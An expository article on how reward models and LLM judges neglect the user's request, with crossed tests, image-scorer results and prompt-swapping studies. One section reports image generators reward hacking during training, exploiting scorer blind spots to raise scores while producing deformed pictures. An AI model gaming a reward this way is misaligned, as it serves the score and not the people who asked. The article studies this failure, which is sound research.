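# Distinguishing intended deviation from error in learned evaluators

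## What a learned evaluator sees, and why the request changes the verdict

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use them because people can check only a small share of these outputs and some training methods need a grade for every attempt. The grade should measure quality, which depends on what someone asked for, but learned evaluators often account poorly for the request.

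An image generator might return the same picture, a cyclist blurred from edge to edge, to two users. One asked for a sharp picture for a shop catalogue, and the other asked for a cyclist smeared by motion, with nothing in focus. A competent grader should mark the picture down for the first user and up for the second, because only the second got what they asked for. The blur is an *error* for the first user, a departure from the usual standard of quality that nothing in the request calls for. For the second user it is a *requested deviation*, which means that the request calls for the departure, openly or by clear implication.

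In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that many of the comparisons used to train evaluators, perhaps most, could be reversed by some further fact about the person asking. They call these comparisons non-basic, after the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it should hold under all conceivable circumstances.

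### Reward models and LLM judges

A *reward model* is a model trained on human preferences to give an output a number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual recipe. Developers collect a request $x$ (the prompt), two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a person's choice between them. They take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single score, $r(x,y)$. Then they adjust the whole until the scores predict the choices, under an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model:

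$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of four points gives about 98%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the collected pairs, where $y_c$ is the output the person chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The loss falls as the chosen output's lead grows.

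The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and the constant can even vary between requests, because both outputs in a pair answer the same request and the constant cancels. Comparing a score of 9 under one request with a score of 7 under another therefore tells us little, since training determines how the model ranks outputs under a single request.

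Once the reward model is fitted, its scores replace the person's judgments. A generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the generator towards outputs that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) lists this fine-tuning as one use of image reward models, along with evaluating generators and filtering their pictures. Fine-tuning is the use that spreads the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model gives every blurred picture a lower score, training on it makes blur rarer, including for users who ask for blur.

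An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade, compare or find faults in outputs. It can work without any preference training. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chat assistants, instructs the model to compare two answers to a user's question on qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, to ignore their order and length, and to end with a letter indicating the winner or a tie. Later benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also use LLM judges, and developers now use judges' verdicts as preference data in place of human ones. It is hard to say in general how far to trust a given judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models over 541,000 judgments and found that a model's rank could shift by as many as 14 places between benchmarks.

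The two kinds of evaluator can be used together. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained image generators against both a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to about five million human votes and a judge model that answers yes-or-no questions drawn from the request, such as whether each requested object appears. They added the judge because, when they optimised a generator against the preference reward alone, the reward kept rising while the pictures stopped improving and then got worse.

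### Scores with and without the request

An *unconditional score* depends only on the output, while a *conditional score* also depends on the request it answers. The LAION aesthetic predictor, for example, gives unconditional scores. Ban and colleagues list it among scorers that rate visual quality without measuring adherence to the prompt. Reward models and general-purpose LLM judges normally receive the request as part of their input, so their scores are conditional in form, but the request may not affect the score.

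A learned evaluator can confuse intended deviation with error in two ways. A *false penalty* is a low score given to a requested deviation because it resembles an error, such as marking down a picture of a blurred cyclist when the user asked for blur. *False credit* is a high score given to an error because it resembles a deliberate choice. An evaluator makes this mistake if it praises the same blur as atmospheric when the user needed a sharp picture for a catalogue.

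An unconditional scorer cannot avoid both errors. It is a function $s(y)$, and the two users hold the same $y$, so both get the same score. A bigger model or better training data might change that score, but cannot produce two different scores. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) ties this limit to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that no judge, however capable, can recover a distinction that its input does not carry. The same limit applies to some judges that receive the user's prompt, because standard judge templates have no slot for the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. If the request for strangeness is in the system prompt, the judge never receives it.

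Intention often shows in a picture. A panning shot keeps the rider sharp and streaks the street behind, which a shaky hand rarely manages, so a good unconditional scorer could learn to tell such a shot from a botched one. It can do this because the two photographs differ. The cyclist file is the same whether or not the user asked for the blur, so the scorer can only judge it by which case is more common. Suppose users asked for the blur in one out of ten such pictures. A scorer that marks them all down is right nine times out of ten, so its average accuracy looks good, but it is wrong about every picture whose blur the user wanted.

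### The crossed test

The *crossed test* checks whether an evaluator uses the request. It requires an ordinary output $y_o$, a deviant output $y_d$, and a request that calls for each, $x_o$ and $x_d$. The evaluator scores both outputs under both requests. If it uses the request, $y_o$ should score higher under $x_o$, and $y_d$ under $x_d$.

If the evaluator ignores the request, its scores reduce to $s(y_o)$ and $s(y_d)$, so, leaving ties aside, the same output wins under both requests. If $s(y_o)$ is larger, the ordinary output wins, which is right under $x_o$ and a false penalty under $x_d$. If $s(y_d)$ is larger, the deviant output wins, which is right under $x_d$ and false credit under $x_o$. Either way, one of the two verdicts is right, so the evaluator's accuracy over any number of such quadruples is exactly 50%.

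An evaluator that ignores the request averages 50% accuracy, but so does random guessing, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. They can be distinguished by counting how often the verdict changes when the request does. *Winoground* (2022), a benchmark of paired images and captions, used a similar idea. Its "image score" credits a model only if the higher-scoring image changes with the caption. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) notes that random guessing passes this test one time in four. A scorer that ignores the caption never passes. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) still uses this design and states the scoring rule for groups of any number of images and captions. For reward models, *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a "flip rate". To measure it, the paper takes comparisons the model gets right, reverses the example preferences given as context without changing either answer, and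 counts how often the model's choice changes.

Pitis and colleagues built a crossed test in text. One item asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza and offers two candidate openings, one about nutrition and history and the other about restaurant profits. The first is better if the asker is a student in a nutrition class, and the second is better if the asker is preparing for a business studies competition. Without that context, all nine models they tried scored between 0.494 and 0.523, close to the value given by the derivation. Given a one-sentence criterion, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.901, and a small reward model they had fine-tuned on reversals of this kind reached 0.985. So evaluators can learn to reverse their preferences when the context changes, at least on items designed to be easy once the context is known.

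A larger and more recent test is less encouraging. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 prompts, in styles ranging from terse and formal to chatty and loose, and then write a request for each answer that made it the right one. An evaluator that ignores the request picks the same answer all four times, so it is right for exactly one request in four (25%) and, by the argument above, gets exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right (50%). The best results among 24 reward models were 49.27% and 69.97%. One small language model that graded answers one at a time scored below both baselines, at 20.02% and 43.77%, probably because ties count as failures. All four answers to each prompt are competent, so the test measures sensitivity to requested style, which is a milder demand than a request for something bad.

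### When fit has to outweigh quality

An evaluator can take the request into account and still fail the crossed test. To see how, suppose the score is a sum of two terms:

$$r(x,y) = q(y) + f(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the general quality of the output and $f$ is how well it fits the request. Real systems come close to this form. Ban and colleagues add a preference term to a term for faithfulness to the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits a trained reward model's score into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. Suppose a clean image has quality 12, an ugly one has quality 2, and an image gets 6 points of fit if it is what the user asked for and 0 otherwise.

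| | Clean image | Ugly image |
|---|---|---|
| User asked for an ordinary picture | 12 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| User asked for an ugly picture | 12 + 0 = 12 | 2 + 6 = 8 |

The request cuts the clean image's lead from 16 points to 4. But the clean image still wins, 12 to 8, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a 4-point lead means a predicted 98% chance that people will prefer it, even though it isn't what was requested. Someone who looked only at which image won would conclude that this scorer ignores requests.

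In general, the requested deviation wins only if

$$f(x_d,y_d) - f(x_d,y_o) > q(y_o) - q(y_d)$$

that is, only if the gain in fit exceeds the gap in quality. In the example the gain is 6 and the gap is 10, so a designer would have to multiply the fit term by more than 1.67 to change the result. False credit obeys the same condition with the roles exchanged. If an evaluator's quality term runs high for strange prose, accidental nonsense will beat a plain answer to a plain request unless the plain answer's gain in fit covers the difference.

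Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied the four-score design to image reward models, and one of their examples shows a large gap between scores. The request was for a badly lit, noisy, low-quality picture. The reward model HPSv3, whose scores run from roughly 0 to 15, gave 0.17 to the image that met the request and 11.56 to a conventional image that did not. These two scores show a false penalty, but the scores under the ordinary request are also needed to tell whether the request had no effect on HPSv3's scores or too little.

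The condition would also explain a puzzle in the results of Pitis and colleagues. They took 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and added an instruction saying that bad examples were wanted and that poor responses should get higher ratings. An evaluator that followed the instruction would agree with the original votes much less than half the time. The fine-tuned model that had scored 0.985 on the reversals still agreed with the votes at a rate of 0.518, down from 0.772 without the instruction. UltraRM, an ordinary reward model, fell only from 0.771 to 0.719. Llama 3 70B Instruct did best, at 0.352. In the pizza test both openings are decent, so a little extra fit decides the verdict, whereas here the fit term has to overcome a real difference in quality. These models are from 2024, and the exact figures have surely dated.

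An alternative to raising the weight on fit is to cancel the reward for specific faults. Ban and colleagues noticed that optimisation pushed their generators towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. They added a detector that applies only to prompts that conflict with photorealism and cancels any positive preference reward the offending image has earned. In the table, cancelling the clean image's 12 points would make the ugly one win, 8 to 0. However, designers must list each such fault in advance.

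### Explicit, implied and absent requests

Requests often imply requirements without stating them. For example, a request for a cartoon rules out photorealism. One item in Zhou and Li's test is about the meaning of "armed robbery", and the request describes a community safety workshop for teenagers. That context is enough to make a casual, wordy answer better than a terse legal one.

A prompt's dialect can also imply what kind of reply is wanted, though this is more disputable. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on texts in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English. The models tended to favour replies in the mainstream variety even when the prompt was in African American Language. If writing in a dialect implies a request for a reply in that dialect, the models are wrongly penalising replies in African American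 Language. Mire and colleagues leave open whether it does, and call for work with the communities who speak African American Language.

Even an explicit request leaves details unspecified. A generator asked for a country road in an Impressionist style may add a woman or some flowers, and Ban and colleagues count that as a legitimate choice. They therefore had a language model sort prompts into strict, neutral and open, and penalised unrequested additions only for the strict ones. Two of them labelled 400 prompts by hand and agreed with the model on 77.8% of the three-way labels, and on 89.5% when the labels were reduced to strict or not strict. People who supply preference data must also guess what the asker wanted, and Pitis and colleagues cite only about 65% agreement between annotators on two-way comparisons.

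Sometimes there is no request. A poet usually has no brief, and a translator who abandons the wording of a source seldom has written permission. The crossed test requires two requests to swap, so it does not apply directly to such work.

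## Image reward models and requests for ugly, blurred or sad pictures

Image generation offers the most direct test of how evaluators treat requested deviations, because a user can ask for a dark, noisy or ugly picture. In a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Guo and colleagues wrote a set of such requests and tried them on both generators and reward models. They count only deliberate departures from convention, not a generator's accidents. Developers tune these systems both to follow instructions and to please people in general, and it is unclear which aim takes priority when a user asks for something most people would dislike.

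### The requests and the pictures

Guo and colleagues drew 300 captions at random from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs. To turn each caption into a request for a bad picture, they used the written guidelines that human raters had followed for VisionReward, an image reward model. They chose twelve traits that the guidelines cover, such as lighting, colour and detail, and took the description of a *bad* rating for each. For every caption, they picked two to four traits at random and had Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), combine the caption and the matching descriptions into one prompt. These prompts can be used to test how a scorer handles requests for ugliness, but not to estimate how often real users make them.

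Ten generators each produced an ordinary picture from the original caption and a deviant one from the rewritten prompt. Reward models then scored both pictures under both prompts, giving the four scores that a crossed test needs. If the deviant picture scores much lower than the ordinary one under the original caption, this also shows that the generator made something conventionally worse.

In one pair from this set, HPSv3 scored a conventional picture 11.56 and the noisy one that the prompt requested 0.17. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that 11.39-point gap gives a predicted chance above 99.99% that people would choose the conventional picture. (HPSv3 treats each score as uncertain, so its own prediction would be a little less extreme.) Two other pairs printed in the paper have smaller gaps in the same direction, 14.56 against 11.89 and 10.43 against 6.50.

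### How often each scorer chose the right picture

A few striking pairs could be unrepresentative, so Guo and colleagues also measured each scorer's accuracy. Generators sometimes fail to make the ugly picture, so the researchers used Qwen3-VL to judge which picture in each pair better fitted the rewritten prompt. They dropped the ties and counted how often each scorer gave the higher score to the picture Qwen3-VL had chosen.

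| Scorer | Preference training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | no | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP | no | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | yes | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| HPS (first version) | yes | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | yes | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| MPS | yes | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | yes | 0.381 | 0.385 |

BLIP and CLIP learned to match images with text and had no training on human preferences. The other six models learned from people's choices between pictures. All six did worse than BLIP and CLIP, though some still did well. PickScore was right 85% of the time. GPT-5 Chat, which Guo and colleagues ran as a second judge, did about as well, agreeing with Qwen3-VL on 85.3% of pairs. HPSv2.1 was right slightly more than half the time, and HPSv3 was right less than half the time.

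The accuracy figures flatter any scorer that tends to pick the deviant picture, because that picture was nearly always the right answer. The paper does not state the proportion, but its other figures imply it. Besides accuracy $A$, it gives an F1 score $F$, which counts correct picks of the deviant picture against both kinds of mistake. Together they fix the share of all pairs in which the scorer correctly picked the deviant picture:

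$$\text{share} = \frac{F(1-A)}{2(1-F)}$$

For CLIP, with $F = 0.954$, the share is 0.90. The deviant picture was therefore right in about nine pairs out of ten or more, and a rule that always chose it would do roughly as well as CLIP. BLIP's F1 of 0.972 instead implies that the deviant picture was right in at most two-thirds of pairs, so one of BLIP's two figures is probably a misprint.

The last column of the table, AUROC, is less sensitive to this imbalance. It is the chance that, given one pair in which the deviant picture is right and one in which the ordinary picture is right, the scorer favours the deviant picture more strongly in the first. A scorer with no information gets 0.5. HPSv3 is still below 0.5, and BLIP and CLIP still score highest, though PickScore's 0.713 looks less impressive than its accuracy did. These figures are rough because there are so few pairs in which the ordinary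 picture is right.

Qwen3-VL both wrote the prompts and decided which answers were correct, which is a reason to doubt those answers. Guo and colleagues compared its ratings with human ones and got a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is good, but there is still enough noise that differences of a few points between the better scorers mean little. HPSv3 scored much too low for this noise to explain. Dropping the ties should also have made the task easier, since it removed the pairs in which neither picture clearly fitted the request better.

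Guo and colleagues computed all four scores needed for the full crossed test but do not report how often a reward model's choice flipped with the prompt. HPSv3 chose the deviant picture in only about 40% of the pairs where that was the right answer, so its pass rate cannot be higher than that. ImageReward probably flips much more often, because it usually chose correctly under the deviant prompt and gave the deviant pictures lower average scores under the original captions for all ten generators.

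### Preference training or weak understanding

The rewritten prompts are long and odd, so a small model might fail to parse them. Guo and colleagues included CLIP and BLIP to test that explanation. HPSv2.1, PickScore and MPS are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and ImageReward is built on BLIP. If the base models can match these prompts to the right pictures, the prompts are not too hard for models of this size, and the reward models' lower scores most likely come from their preference training. BLIP scores 0.965 and ImageReward 0.762, while CLIP scores 0.913 and HPSv2.1 0.565.

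HPSv3 starts from a much larger vision-language model of the Qwen family, so we can't use CLIP and BLIP to judge how it would have done without preference training. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*. They had each model score the same picture with a correct caption and a wrong one, and checked which caption got the higher score. Because the picture is the same both times, its general quality cancels out and only its fit with the caption matters. Averaged over tests of composition, position and counting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B without preference training scored 89.4%, HPSv3 76.5% and CLIP 68.2%.

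In these results, preference training appears to damage understanding too, which complicates the claim that understanding is not the problem. The size of the damage is uncertain because Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting point, while the HPSv3 paper names the older Qwen2-VL. Part of the gap may therefore be a difference between two generations of Qwen. However, Su and colleagues saw a similar loss when they themselves fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on preferences.

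Weak understanding of prompts still cannot be the main explanation for HPSv3's results. HPSv3 beats CLIP by 8 points at choosing the caption that fits a picture, but trails it by 53 points at choosing the picture that fits an ugly request. A scorer that gives image quality more weight than fit to the prompt would produce this pattern, because quality cancels out when captions are compared for the same picture but not when different pictures are compared. The comparison is indirect, since the captions used by Su and colleagues describe objects and their positions rather than blur or gloom. Su and colleagues attribute the neglect of the prompt to training pairs in which a model can often predict the winner from looks alone.

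Nano Banana, a Google generator, follows requests for ugly pictures well, and HPSv3 scored its deviant pictures 9.35 points below the ordinary ones under the original captions. The better a generator carries out such a request, the larger the loss in quality score that a better fit to the request has to offset.

### Sad faces, photographs and paintings

A picture of a sad face need not be a bad picture, so requests for negative emotion test a scorer without asking it to reward poor quality. On their conference poster, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) show one face edited into several expressions. HPSv3 gave the happy version 14.60, the sad one 12.80, the angry one 11.40 and the frightened one 10.60. They also measured how often scorers picked the right face when the prompt asked for a negative emotion:

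| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

HPSv3 scored the happy face higher for 81% of the prompts that requested anger. ImageReward performed close to chance on anger and fear, although it did fairly well on requests for ugliness. A reward model that handles one kind of requested deviation correctly may therefore still penalize another.

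A machine-made "ugly" picture may just be a botched one, so the same group also used 2,928 real photographs from a professional site, with effects such as painterly blur and ghostly shapes. HPSv3 scored clean images that lacked the requested style 5.9 points higher than the photographs that had it. The test assumes that the photographers intended these effects, which is reasonable for people who choose what to publish, though some of the pictures may be lucky accidents. Even an accidentally blurred photograph meets a request that describes the blur.

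The evidence from paintings is weaker. Guo and colleagues scored about 10,000 artworks from LAPIS, a dataset of many styles and genres, and found that they scored significantly lower than AI-generated images. Some reward models even ranked them below images from early generators such as DALL-E mini. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of about 3. But nobody painted these works to a prompt, so the crossed test does not apply, and paintings are out-of-distribution for scorers trained mostly on AI images and photographs. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause makes little difference to the harm, because users ask generators for historical styles and a generator trained on these scores will learn to avoid them. That is a fair prediction, but it is not evidence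 that the scorers ignored a request.

### Whose choices the scorers learned from

Something must explain why PickScore does so much better than HPSv3, and their training data is an obvious place to look. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, compare the main preference datasets, including whether the choices came from users of image generators or from recruited annotators. Their figures can be set beside the accuracies on ugly requests:

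| Reward model | Who chose | Pairs in the dataset | Accuracy on ugly requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | users | 584,000 | 0.851 |
| HPS (first version) | users | 25,000 | 0.835 |
| ImageReward | annotators | 137,000 | 0.762 |
| MPS | annotators | 918,000 | 0.706 |
| HPSv2.1 | annotators | 798,000 | 0.565 |
| HPSv3 | annotators and Midjourney users | 1,170,000 | 0.381 |

The two models trained only on users' choices rank highest. Such training might help because someone who has asked for a murky picture will tend to choose the murky one, whereas an annotator looking at a stranger's prompt may pick the better-looking one. But six models are too few to establish this, and they also differ in age, size and design. ImageReward scores higher than the first HPS on AUROC, and HPSv3 ranks last even though its data includes choices made by users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator.

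HPSv3's data also went through unusually strict filtering. Twenty professional artists first labelled 600 pairs of pictures, and candidate annotators had to agree with them on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each training pair on aesthetics, match to the prompt and overall coherence. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on pairs where agreement exceeded 95%, except for the Midjourney pairs, for which they used the users' own picks.

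With at most 19 annotators, agreement above 95% seems to require a unanimous vote, since 18 out of 19 is 94.7%. Suppose that one person in five prefers the stranger of two pictures, and that nine annotators vote independently. They all choose the conventional picture with probability $0.8^9$, or about 13%, and all choose the strange one with probability $0.2^9$, or about one in two million. If the pair passes the filter, the odds are more than 260,000 to 1 that it records the conventional choice, so the minority's preference almost never appears in the filtered data.

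Guo and colleagues object to the filter because it discards the disagreements in which unconventional tastes would show. They add that almost 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. The filter would keep a request for an ugly picture if every annotator followed the prompt and chose the ugly one. But such requests are likely to divide annotators, who must weigh both beauty and match to the prompt with no fixed rule for combining them. The argument is based on how the data was collected, not on an experiment with the filter removed.

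Aesthetic preferences also shaped the dataset before any annotator voted. Ma and colleagues scored the real photographs with an automatic aesthetic predictor and kept only the top 10% in each category, which removed most unconventional photographs.

Annotators' instructions affect how strongly their rankings favor attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces, some by image fidelity or quality and others by aesthetic preference. Both groups ranked the faces they found attractive higher, even among real photographs of similar technical quality, but the effect was stronger under the aesthetic instruction. ImageReward, whose annotators were told to consider match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, showed less of this bias than four other preference-trained models.

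### Generators trained on these scores

Guo and colleagues tested how far a reward model's preferences carry over to generators. For each generator, they compared the scores of an ordinary picture and one made from a prompt asking for ugliness, both scored against the original caption. A small gap means that asking for ugliness barely changed how conventional the picture looked. On HPSv3's scale, the gap was 3.17 points for Flux Dev and only 1.11 for DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev tuned on preference scores. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's picture for the ugly prompt showed the requested traits no better than its ordinary picture did. HPSv3 is an awkward measure here, but the vision-language judge that rated the requested traits one by one also found a smaller change for DanceFlux than for Flux Dev.

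Training on PickScore also reduced the gap, from 5.18 to 2.78 points for the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, although PickScore is the best of the preference-trained scorers on requests for ugly images. A scorer can thus rank most such pairs correctly and still push a generator towards conventional images. One likely reason is that few training prompts ask for anything ugly, so the generator learns to make polished images by default, even when asked for something else.

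Some preference-tuned generators kept this ability. Playground, a preference-tuned relative of the generator SDXL, had a slightly larger gap than SDXL. Flux Krea had the largest gap of the Flux models, and Guo and colleagues suggest its developers tuned it only lightly, or towards a less general taste.

The cleanest causal evidence comes from an experiment in which Mannering and colleagues kept the generators' weights fixed. They asked several generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted the random noise from which each picture starts, over 20 steps, to raise its HPSv2.1 score. A separate model rated attractiveness from 0 to 1. For PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 over 5,000 images. Its images followed the prompt before the optimisation but not after, even though the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348.

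The same problem can affect requests for a particular style, even one that is neither ugly nor sad. In a single example from Su and colleagues, a generator trained on HPSv3 was prompted for a flat vector logo on a white background and produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one.

### Is a pleasing default a fault?

One defence of these scorers is that most people want attractive pictures, so a default that pleases the majority is practical, and that the requested traits are technical flaws with little to do with art. Guo and colleagues reply that only one of their twelve traits, clarity, could count as a technical flaw, and that photographers often blur pictures on purpose. This overstates their case, because one of their own prompts asks for a low-quality picture full of noise. Their other replies are stronger. They argue that people use image generators for control, and that an editing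 program that refused to blur a picture would seem absurd. They also point out that Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image handle both conventional and ugly requests well, so developers can serve both groups of users.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may favour general taste when the user has expressed no preference, and they do not call the reward models' behaviour a technical failure, since the models do what their developers trained them to do. A system can produce pleasing images by default and still obey an explicit request to do otherwise. The defence still has some merit as an argument about priorities. If such requests are rare, a developer who picks a scorer by its average accuracy loses little by neglecting them, and we cannot tell how rare they are from prompts built from a rating guide.

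### Faults that the scorers let through

If reward models gave requested ugliness low scores because they penalize flaws in general, they should also penalize flaws that nobody requested. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* on 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same ordinary prompt, but human annotators had marked only one as containing artifacts, meaning structural faults such as warped rackets, duplicated limbs and objects that merge into each other.

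The second version of HPS scored the sound picture higher in 108 pairs and the faulty one higher in 94, an accuracy of 0.53, which is indistinguishable from guessing. ImageReward had an accuracy of 0.68, and the LAION aesthetic predictor had 0.42. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPS gave the sound picture 0.2795 and the faulty one 0.2988.

The HPS family therefore makes both kinds of error. HPSv2.1 often marks down ugliness that the user requested, and its close relative HPSv2 often fails to mark down deformities that nobody requested. ImageReward makes both mistakes less often. Hong and colleagues did not test PickScore or HPSv3 on these pairs, so this evidence doesn't show whether the scorer harshest on requested ugliness also misses artifacts. The test also can't show why a faulty picture scored well. The scorer may have treated the fault as a stylistic choice, which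 would be false credit in the strict sense, or the fault may not have affected its score.

Generators exploit this weakness during training. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, on several rewards, and every one led to structural artifacts, such as a human body merged with a bear's head. Training on HPS also pushed the pictures towards unnaturally vivid colours. When they trained the larger version of Janus-Pro on HPS, an LLM judge's average rating for aesthetics rose from 0.55 to 0.65, while its average rating for realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47.

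As a remedy, they built their own scorer by optimising the wording of a judge prompt, and it reached 0.80 on the 202 pairs. The final prompt exempts deliberate styles and surreal elements, but the scorer receives only the picture, so its input doesn't show whether the user asked for a man with a bear's head.

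## Reward models that score the answer and neglect the prompt

Reward models for text receive the prompt but may make little use of it. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Mao and colleagues gave a reward model the wrong prompts and found that its preferences between answers barely changed.

### The prompt-swapping test

They used QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, and pairs of answers from two datasets its developers had trained it on. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score. They then kept both answers, swapped in other prompts drawn at random from the dataset, and computed the gap again. The new gaps centred on the original value. An answer that led by three points with its own prompt would typically still lead by about three points with a random one.

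A random prompt provides only a limited test, though, because it may suit neither answer. If both answers explain how to file a tax return and the new prompt asks for a birthday poem, neither is useful, but a human grader might still prefer the better-written one. The test therefore shows that the prompt contributes little to the score gap, but only a crossed test can show what the model would do with a prompt that made the losing answer the right one.

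### Deleting the question from a maths problem

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran a related test on reward models for mathematics, which estimate the probability that a worked solution is correct. They generated 32 solutions per question, cut one part of the input at a time, and measured how much the score changed. Deleting the question generally changed the score least, deleting the last half of the steps often changed it more, and leaving only the final answer changed it most.

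They also used the reward models to pick the best of several solutions and measured how often the chosen one was correct. These are average accuracies, in percent, over four sets of maths problems:

| Input to the reward model | Qwen 7B generator, best of 16 | Llama 1B generator, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 35.2 |
| Question deleted | 67.2 | 32.2 |
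| First half of the steps deleted | 66.4 | 32.2 |
| Last half of the steps deleted | 64.5 | 32.6 |
| Question swapped for another | 64.7 | 24.0 |

Deleting the question reduced performance by almost nothing for the Qwen generator but by 3 points for the Llama generator, about as much as deleting half the solution, so the question is not always the least important part.

The last row suggests that these models do use the question when it contradicts the solution. If they ignored it, they would choose just as well with the wrong question as with the right one. Instead, accuracy with the wrong question was roughly the same as with no selection, which is what we would expect if the models rated every candidate as wrong and chose more or less at random. Deleting the question may do little harm because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, so the model can infer most of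 the question from the answer.

When a prompt asks for a deviation, such as a story full of spelling mistakes, the response rarely contains evidence of the request. A reward model that ignores the prompt therefore usually can't tell that the mistakes were intended.

### Why preference training permits neglect

The Bradley-Terry loss falls as the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers widens, whatever produces the gap. If a model ignores the prompt and gives the chosen answer a lead of $g$, its loss on that comparison is $-\log\sigma(g)$, which is 0.69 when $g$ is 0, 0.13 when $g$ is 2, and 0.02 when $g$ is 4. A large enough lead can therefore bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero without the model using the prompt.

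This works because each pair of answers usually appears with only one prompt. The number of possible answers vastly exceeds the size of any dataset, as Mao and colleagues point out, so the same two answers almost never turn up again under a prompt that reverses the verdict. If they did, a model that ignored the prompt would have to give the same gap both times, and its total loss would be

$$-\log\sigma(g) - \log\sigma(-g)$$

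This sum is smallest at $g = 0$, where it equals 1.39, or 0.69 per comparison, which is the loss from guessing. On such data, only a model whose scores depend on the prompt can do better.

Pitis and colleagues built their dataset of over 20,000 paired items from such reversals. They contrast it with the only earlier preference dataset that included contexts, in which verdicts with the context correlated highly with verdicts without it. A model could therefore do well on the earlier dataset while learning little about using context.

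### Splitting the gap in two

To measure neglect, Mao and colleagues write a reward model's score as a sum of two terms, which correspond roughly to general quality and fit to the request:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{free}}(y) + r_{\text{rel}}(x,y)$$

The *prompt-free reward* depends only on the answer, while the *prompt-related reward* depends on the prompt and the answer together. The gap between two answers splits in the same way:

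$$\Delta(x) = \Delta_{\text{free}} + \Delta_{\text{rel}}(x)$$

Mao and colleagues describe the prompt-free gap on their conference poster as the preference the model would have without the prompt, and the prompt-related gap as the preference information that the prompt adds.

There are endless ways to split a number into two parts, so they need a rule for choosing one. They begin by turning gaps into verdicts. Since $\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability that the first answer wins, every gap defines a random yes-or-no verdict, and they consider four of these:

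- $W$ is the full model's verdict when it has the prompt.
- $\tilde W$ is the full model's verdict with the prompt hidden. Its probability is the average of $\sigma(\Delta(x))$ over the prompts that could have led to these two answers.
- $Z$ is the verdict from the prompt-related gap alone.
- $\tilde Z$ is the verdict from the prompt-free gap alone.

The rule uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the variables are independent. Mao and colleagues require that

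$$I(Z;\tilde W) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\tilde Z;\tilde W) = I(\tilde Z;W)$$

The condition on $Z$ keeps the model's prompt-free preference out of the prompt-related part. The condition on $\tilde Z$ keeps information about the prompt out of the prompt-free part by requiring that the prompt-free verdict reveal no more about $W$ than about $\tilde W$. This second condition provably holds if the prompt-free gap depends only on the two answers.

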